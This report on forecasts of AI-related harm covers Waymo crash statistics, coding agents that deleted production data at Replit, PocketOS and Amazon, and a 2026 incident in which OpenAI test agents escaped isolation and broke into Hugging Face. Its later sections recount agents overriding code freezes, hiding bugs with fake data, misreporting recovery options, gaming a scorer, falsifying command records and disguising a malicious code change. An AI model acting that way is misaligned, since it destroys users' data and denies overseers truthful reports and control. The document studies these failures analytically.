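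Some incidents raise doubts about the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its fleet for a software update after its cars drove past stopped school buses. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA began to investigate whether the car had been cautious enough for a street full of children, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*. The car may not be legally at fault, but a careful human driver might have slowed down before the child appeared.

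Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was usually because they were too cautious, especially when they stopped in a bad place.

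In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a San Francisco freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The crash would not have happened without the Waymo's error, but nothing appears to have touched the Waymo, so the crash would not count in the company's published comparison with human drivers.

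### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo publishes crash rates for 271.3 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares them with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The human rates come from police records, which miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash with contact, whoever was at fault, and leaves out the rest because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit.

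By this method, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. The reduction was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404. It was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. This fits the pattern in the crash reports, since careful driving does more to keep a car from hitting others than to keep others from hitting it.

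Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies 3 crashes where 58 were expected. Because 3 is such a small number, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%, though even the low end would be a large improvement. The city figures imply that one of the three crashes was in the Phoenix area and two were in San Francisco, so the fatal crashes in Tempe and San Francisco were probably two of the three. A 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore does not necessarily mean a 95% reduction in deaths.

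Waymo's staff chose the method, and the company profits from the result. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method in papers that cover up to 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the data behind the newer figures. Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's safety more independently, although they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage and on companies' descriptions of their own crashes. They read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. By that standard, driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

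| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, all areas: Waymo / humans | 0.67 / 3.77 | 0.28 / 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |
| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco: Waymo / humans | 0.67 / 6.71 | 0.31 / 1.27 |
| Reduction | 90% | 76% |

The two overall reductions are almost the same, but they come from very different rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than five times the IIHS study's. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives extra weight to busy central streets while Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area. Waymo's choice makes sense if its cars mostly drive on dangerous streets, but it makes the result depend on a model of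 where crashes happen. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67) with the lower human rate (1.27), and Waymo's rate is still 47% lower.

Teoh and colleagues point out other weaknesses. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, based on only two crashes, and for crashes with cyclists, based on only three. The average human driver is also an easy standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be worse than a sober, attentive driver.

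The advocacy group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes. Miller (2026) rejects this as wrong. The claim looks weak because Waymo's published miles all come from other cities, and the company counted only about three serious or fatal crashes.

These results do not apply to other companies. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) reports that NHTSA's data contain 1,493 separate crashes with an automated driving system engaged, but that only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the public has no common standard for judging companies' safety claims because the data are inconsistent.

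### RAND's 275 million miles

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a dangerous fleet could drive for years without one. In 2016 RAND worked out how far a fleet would have to go to rule that out. It took the American death rate for 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn). Setting that chance to 5% gives

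n = −ln(0.05)/r = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death shows, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far. When RAND published the calculation, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). At the end of June 2026, Waymo's published total was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they must have passed that mark soon afterwards.

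However, RAND's figure assumes no deaths at all, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. Every death raises the number of miles needed:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 5 | 965 million |

The human death rate includes people who died through someone else's mistake, so these deaths belong in the comparison even if Waymo's cars did not cause them. Waymo could more reasonably object that RAND's rate counts each death once, while a crash between two cars involves both of them. A typical human-driven car is therefore involved in fatal crashes more often than 1.09 times per 100 million miles. Figures from Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of involvement on comparable streets at about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271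 million miles. They seem to have been in two, excluding the Dallas death, which came later and in a city outside the published total. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 6% chance of two or fewer. This is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the human rate comes from slightly different cities and years.

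Waymo agrees that its cars haven't driven far enough to produce a separate result on deaths. Its researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can produce results before anyone dies, but these results depend on Waymo's own model of how its car would behave.

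Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, thinks Waymo will need about a billion miles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. This roughly matches the table, since five deaths in a billion miles would be few enough to meet RAND's test. Measuring the size of an improvement takes even more miles. RAND estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, though *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises that estimate for using a statistical approximation that works badly when crashes are few.

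All these calculations treat crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for human drivers, because one driver's lapse of attention doesn't make others inattentive. But robotaxis share software, so one faulty update could affect thousands of cars on the same day, and the miles they drove before the update would provide little evidence about that risk.

### Which forecasts held up

The forecasts of large fleets were badly wrong. Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020 and started its service only in June 2025, in Austin, with employees on board to monitor the cars. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, the most successful of these companies, had roughly 3,000 cars in 2026, about 0.3% of the number Musk had promised for 2020.

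The forecasts of lives saved look better per mile than in total. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But at RAND's death rate for human drivers, 271 million miles of driving would lead to only about three deaths, so Waymo can have saved a few lives at most. The New Republic reports that 36,640 people died on US roads in a single year. In September 2026 Waymo claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury because of its cars. Waymo got that number by estimating how many crashes its cars had prevented and assuming one injured person per crash. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the crash figure for human drivers, so "at least" overstates its certainty.

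The warnings of a backlash were right about individual companies. Uber's programme ended after a death, and Cruise's ended after an injury in a crash that a human driver had started. The warnings were wrong if they meant that the public would reject the technology altogether, since Waymo kept expanding after both crashes and after the fatal collisions of 2025. Waymo's cars have not yet clearly caused a death, though, so Mawakana's prediction remains untested. Even the deaths of animals have led to protests, and a San Francisco supervisor, Jackie Fielder, has called for residents to vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

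The crashes were separate events spread over years, and each of those described here killed one to three people. None came close to the 50 or 100 deaths in the disaster forecasts, although a forecasting question that adds up deaths over a long period could count them together. Most of the deaths involved driver assistance, and its overall effect is the hardest to judge. Carmakers don't have to publish how far people drive with these systems on, so nobody can say whether the systems have caused more deaths than they have prevented.

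## Users' coding and computer-use agents that destroyed data or money

People who use AI agents to write code or operate a computer are formally in charge, like the driver of a Level 2 car, but the software can act before they can step in. A coding agent reads a project's files, runs commands and calls other companies' services, often many steps in a row, and a single mistaken command can delete a database.

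### What people expected of agents

Agents first caused wide alarm in the spring of 2023. Auto-GPT, an open-source program, let OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into steps and carry them out in a loop, with access to the web and to files. By default it asked the user to approve each step. Within days an anonymous user turned the approvals off, named the result ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. Auto-GPT was far more likely to get stuck in a loop than to hurt anyone. People who raised the alarm rarely predicted when harm would occur or how much, so there is little to compare with what happened later.

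Rob Toews predicted more specifically in Forbes that the first "real AI safety incident" would come in 2025, meaning that an AI system would act against people's wishes, for example by secretly copying itself to another server. He expected people to stop it before it did real harm. In Manifold's market *The first real AI safety incident will occur*, traders gave his prediction a 40% chance on 30 October 2025. They were betting on Toews's own verdict, which the market's creator had promised to adopt.

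A trader who distrusted Toews's past verdicts created a market with firmer definitions, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* A "serious incident" required a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. Deleting important data from a production system, the live version that a business depends on, could count as a "cybersecurity incident". An agent counted as misaligned only if, beyond any doubt, it had acted maliciously and intentionally in pursuit of goals that neither its user nor its developers intended. On 24 May 2025, traders put the chance of a misaligned agent causing a serious incident at 47%, and a cybersecurity incident at 46%. Those probabilities look high for such a strict test, and one commenter doubted that anything could ever pass it.

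The 2026 forecast is about money. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* resolves Yes if an agent causes a disaster that meets these conditions:

- The company was worth more than $10 billion beforehand.
- People inside the company started the agent and meant no harm.
- The agent did the damage itself. Faulty code that a human approved does not count, and neither does bad advice that a human followed.
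- The loss is clearly over $1 billion, or the company goes bankrupt, or its market value drops to half its earlier low for the year.

Traders gave this a 21% chance on 19 April 2026. If the risk was constant, that forecast implied about a 3% chance of it happening in December, given that it hadn't happened by then. The Binance theft in October was large enough to count, but the market excludes harm that hackers intend.

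The $1 billion question's price was also hard to reconcile with that of Manifold's loss-of-control market, which was lower, at 22%, on the same day even though its threshold was only $100 million. The discrepancy probably arose because only seven people had traded on the $1 billion question.

### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a Replit agent that builds apps from a conversation. He had told it to change nothing without permission (a "code freeze"). The agent still had access to the live database and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

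When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when some queries came back empty. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the database, which might have stopped him from trying. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and it worked. Replit had already documented that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack.

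The agent made other unreliable statements. Lemkin complained that it had covered up bugs with fake data and reports and filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although he had been using Replit for only about a week.

The eventual loss was some time and a good deal of trust. The only firm dollar figure is Lemkin's bill for using the agent, which had reached $607.70 on top of his subscription after three and a half days. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. Replit also started work on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

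### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its live database in a similar way nine months later. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The project's settings contained explicit safety rules.

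The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that one command then deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the backups Railway kept on the same volume.

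Railway confirms the main facts but disputes Crane's claim that it offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the programming interface that the agent used had no such delay.

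That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway turned out to have off-site disaster backups, and by 27 April it had restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Several small businesses had a chaotic weekend, but Crane put no dollar figure on the disruption. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported that he remained "bullish" on AI.

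### Amazon and Kiro

The most disputed case involves a much larger company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 AWS engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption, as The Decoder reports. Employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and that no second person had to approve these changes, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*.

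Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only one service in one of 39 regions: AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to production systems.

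These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon disputes the cause, but it did not deny in its public reply that Kiro had deleted the environment. An engineer had too much access, and an agent used it to make a drastic repair that a person might have hesitated to make. Outsiders can't know what the engineer would have done without Kiro, so they can't tell whether AI was a necessary cause. Amazon's reply does not mention what Kiro told the engineers afterwards.

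Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". The reference to AI was removed before the meeting, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026).

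Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Even if the outage had cost a billion dollars, it would not have counted in the 2026 market, because a human took the action.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

An agent can also do harm that restoring a backup can't undo. In February 2026, an agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code because contributions had to come from people. According to Willison (2026), the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal agents, and had its own account on the code-sharing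 site GitHub.

The agent's anonymous owner later came forward and called the project a social experiment, Shambaugh writes in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on a schedule with very little supervision and used models from several companies, according to Longterm Wiki's article of the same title.

Shambaugh considers the attack a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory. It resembles the manipulation Toews had in mind, though it came about six weeks too late for his forecast. But an anonymous owner has an obvious reason to deny having ordered the post, and if he did order it, this was misuse. The attack damaged Shambaugh's reputation but caused no loss of data or money. The damage spread when, by his account, a reporter at Ars Technica published AI-fabricated quotes about the episode.

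### How a small task turns into a deletion

In the three deletions, the agents had more access than they needed. Lemkin's agent could reach live data while building an app, Crane's found a token for the whole account, and Kiro had its engineer's role, which was broader than expected. None of them had to bypass any security. Railway's system accepted the deletion command because the token was valid, as it would have if Crane had sent the command himself.

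Lemkin and Crane had relied on written instructions for protection. A model usually follows such instructions, but not always, whereas a permission is a limit that another computer enforces. Lemkin concluded that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in such apps, and Crane called system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives) "advisory, not enforcing". The repairs support this view, since all three companies added separation, delay or human review.

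Agents also seem worse than people at noticing that something has gone wrong. Abdelwahab says people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, while agents tend to carry on and can make things worse. Abdelwahab has an interest in blaming the agent, but his claim is consistent with Lemkin's experience. Lemkin's agent violated a second code freeze within seconds of him complaining that it had violated the first.

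The written confessions are much weaker evidence than the logs. A language model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may have little to do with what led to the command. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked and had broken every principle it was given, and Crane presents this as the agent going "on the record". The logs can show that the agent deleted the volume without being asked, but not that it panicked or guessed, so neither deletion comes close to the proof of malice that Manifold's 2025 market required for a misaligned agent. Both would fit that market's general definition of a cybersecurity incident, although the PocketOS deletion happened too late to count.

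### How often this happens

There appears to be no public figure for how often agents destroy data or money, per task or per user. Techzine reports that there is no evidence that errors are more frequent with AI tools, but such evidence would be hard to find without a count of errors and tasks. One senior AWS employee spoke of at least two outages, calling them "small but entirely foreseeable", while Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is false.

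Vanlightly describes Google's Gemini CLI agent deleting a user's files within days of the Replit incident. Crane lists several earlier cases involving Cursor, including one in which an agent deleted $57,000 worth of a content management system. These cases became public because the victims had an audience or an employee talked to a reporter, but most people who lose a folder restore it without telling anyone.

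### Why the losses stayed small

It would take about 17,500 losses of $57,000 to total $1 billion. An interruption is unlikely to cost that much, because a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would have to shut down completely for more than five weeks to lose $1 billion in sales. Lemkin was running an experiment, PocketOS was a small business, and Kiro disrupted one minor service. Somebody noticed quickly each time, and copies of the lost data still existed at Replit and Railway.

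Backups help only when the damage is deletion. They can't reverse a payment or undo a leak. According to ArcaMax, one of Meta's agents exposed sensitive user data to the company's engineers without permission, which Meta classed among its most severe kinds of security incident. The data stayed inside Meta, but an agent with access to email or a public website could have sent it outside the company. None of the agents in the four main cases moved money, but an agent that could trade or pay suppliers might lose a great deal before anyone checked.

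Limits on agents' access are also weakening. Mike McKenna, who sells software for monitoring agents, told ArcaMax about a security team that did not know how many agents it was running or how much they could reach, because the agents had inherited access. He has a financial interest in such stories, but this one matches the case of Crane's forgotten token. Harm is also harder to detect quickly when agents run on a schedule, as the one that attacked Shambaugh did, or when one person monitors dozens of them.

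Companies that host data can still add delays and undo buttons, which will probably prevent many repeats, but so far they have mostly added them after an accident. Replit's promise in July 2025 to separate test and live databases did not protect Railway's customers the following April. Human review also keeps some errors small, but it is slow, and companies adopt agents largely to save people's time. If Amazon had let an agent act directly on information from the outdated wiki page, the same mistake could have counted under the 2026 market, provided it was expensive enough.

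## Developers' agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They did this without being given access, unlike the agents that deleted data at Replit and PocketOS, which used access that people had given them, usually by accident.

Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers all of it, from the first odd behaviour that spring to the clean-up. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's report, according to Fortune (2026), but it mostly covers the week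 from 7 to 13 July.

### The task OpenAI had set

ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, agents could use only the intended weakness, and any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

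Many of the tasks were impossible because nobody could retrieve the flag through the intended weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs have this flaw, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

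### From a message board to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared internal service meant for supplying software packages. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages on this makeshift message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them, at most a few percent of all the agents, had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. But METR found that among the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

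The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, agreed on ways to veto a plan, and started signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group.

The agents had found a way to work out the flags within hours. But they inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. Most of their joint work went into finding a way to fool that scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

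OpenAI explains the behavior more simply, as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. METR's explanation is probably more accurate, because agents that already had their flags had little reason to look for solutions. METR also based its explanation on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning.

The agents attacked another company to get around a scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

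METR's evidence is weaker because the transcripts were so long that its investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to do most of the reading. They found that it made mistakes and uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates of the inquiry and could remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says it marked any important removals. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

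### The damage

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on the afternoon of 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level control across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, collected production passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a code change, which never reached Hugging Face's live systems.

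Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. The agents took over a customer's computing environment at Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored stolen material in an account at a company that OpenAI does not name.

The damage to Hugging Face seems to have been mostly stolen information and the cost of cleaning up. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Neither OpenAI nor METR gives a dollar figure for the losses.

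The attack weakened partly by luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in its research systems. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

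The company stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May and first got around the internet restrictions on 26 May. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

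A week later, heavy traffic from the agents took the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it had found. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. It believes that its new monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert might not have been enough, since the security team also received one in June and let the test continue. The company now expects staff to pause an experiment if they cannot rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes, which addresses that mistake more directly than the monitoring does.

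### Loss of control or a badly built test

One fairly reassuring explanation is that the attack resulted from what OpenAI calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The company gave unusually persistent agents impossible tasks, removed their usual safeguards and connected them to a service that they could all write to. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and software that it gives to customers. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

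But faults in the test don't explain why the agents were willing to break into another company. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Nobody had told them to do this, and the rules of the task were clear.

OpenAI's findings suggest that training had encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the model's training runs. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue what its developers intend)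 as of security.

The events kept happening, so it's also hard to call them a rare coincidence. Agents got around the restrictions in May, gained administrator access to the package service in June and escaped again in July after OpenAI had repaired the service. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found tools left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left 7 of 700 attackers, who might have achieved very little alone or might have been enough.

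The incident was a real loss of control, though faults in the test made it much more likely. It is less clear how far the behaviour would carry over to ordinary use. The evidence about training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

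### Other companies and other tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had also broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured, and if the agents couldn't tell real organisations from practice targets, these break-ins are much weaker evidence of the models' intentions than the one at Hugging Face, where the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was out of bounds.

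The UK AI Security Institute has tested this kind of behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its hacking filters switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. These figures do not show how often the models would attack real systems in normal use.

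The agents' unofficial communication wasn't unique to OpenAI either. METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

### Earlier predictions about behaviour

Rob Toews expected the "first real AI safety incident" in 2025, and expected people to stop it before it did real harm. If the Hugging Face attack was that incident, it came about seven months later than he expected, and people didn't stop it in time.

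The attack also fits the behaviour described in Manifold's loss-of-control market for 2026, because the agents evaded human oversight and acted in ways their developers did not intend. But no public estimate of the losses comes close to the market's $100 million threshold. One trader had found it hard to imagine an incident that costly unless the system could also install itself permanently on unsecured servers. The July agents ran programs on other organisations' computers, but Hugging Face shut them out within days.

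### The question about deception

Two of the questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote from their interviews on AI risk concern behaviour more than the size of the damage. One is whether there will be a "deceptive behavior warning shot" by 2030. The answer is Yes if any one of three conditions is met.

The question can resolve Yes if an inquiry into an unintended action by a system from one of the top three AI companies reports that the system acted, "or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers". Concealment counts, even if it is passive. The company can run the inquiry itself, so OpenAI's report qualifies, assuming OpenAI is one of the top three.

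OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The company calls these "deception attempts". METR found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. All the cases it noticed were small tests of the technique.

The agents aimed all this at the automated scorer. OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and METR never saw them say they were altering the record to fool people. A strict judge could therefore say that they did not deceive their developers. But the developers use the scorer to check the agents' work, and someone who falsifies an exam paper deceives the examiners even if a machine marks it. The question also requires only that a system "may have" acted deceptively, so this condition is probably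 met.

Another case more clearly involved deception aimed at people, although they were outside OpenAI. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a false, harmless-looking description. METR calls this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive".

The question can also resolve Yes if the system causes at least $10,000 of damage and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans from human observers. This condition is probably not met. Rebuilding the affected servers must have cost more than $10,000, but nobody appears to have convened a panel, and METR's findings suggest that the target was the scorer rather than human observers.

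The easiest way to get a Yes is for a top AI company to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour "or something equivalent". OpenAI's report does this almost word for word. The condition doesn't require harm, so the results of a routine safety test could have met it even before July 2026.

The question should therefore resolve Yes, years before its deadline. But the expert who suggested the idea had a narrower case in mind, in which a system does something bad or deceptive "at deployment" and analysts later conclude that it was not a mistake. The written question left out the deployment condition, which the internal model did not meet because it never reached customers.

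### The question about power-seeking

The other question is whether, by 2050, AI developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own systems after it autonomously shows any of several "power-seeking behaviors". These include taking over a bank account, manipulating people, seizing weapons, spreading itself, escaping its developers' limits and hacking.

| Condition | What happened in July 2026 | Met? |
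|---|---|---|
| The system cost at least $5 million to develop | OpenAI gives no cost, but describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost certainly |
| It autonomously showed at least one of the listed behaviours | Its agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions and hacked Hugging Face | Yes |
| Its developers then tried "to disable or destroy" it | OpenAI shut the model down, locked its weights and stopped its training | Yes, on a plain reading |

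The cost is not much of an obstacle. For comparison, AlphaGo Zero, a board-game system from 2017, cost $35 million according to an estimate cited in the question.

Whether the agents met the requirement for autonomous hacking is harder to judge, because OpenAI had told them to hack. But it had not told them to hack Hugging Face, and they also met the separate condition about escaping their developers' limits.

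It is hard to describe what OpenAI did to the model as anything other than disabling it. The company told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and METR's investigators could not run the model even for their inquiry. The strongest argument against this is that OpenAI kept the model's weights and has rules for bringing models back under tighter restrictions, but a disabled system does not have to stay disabled.

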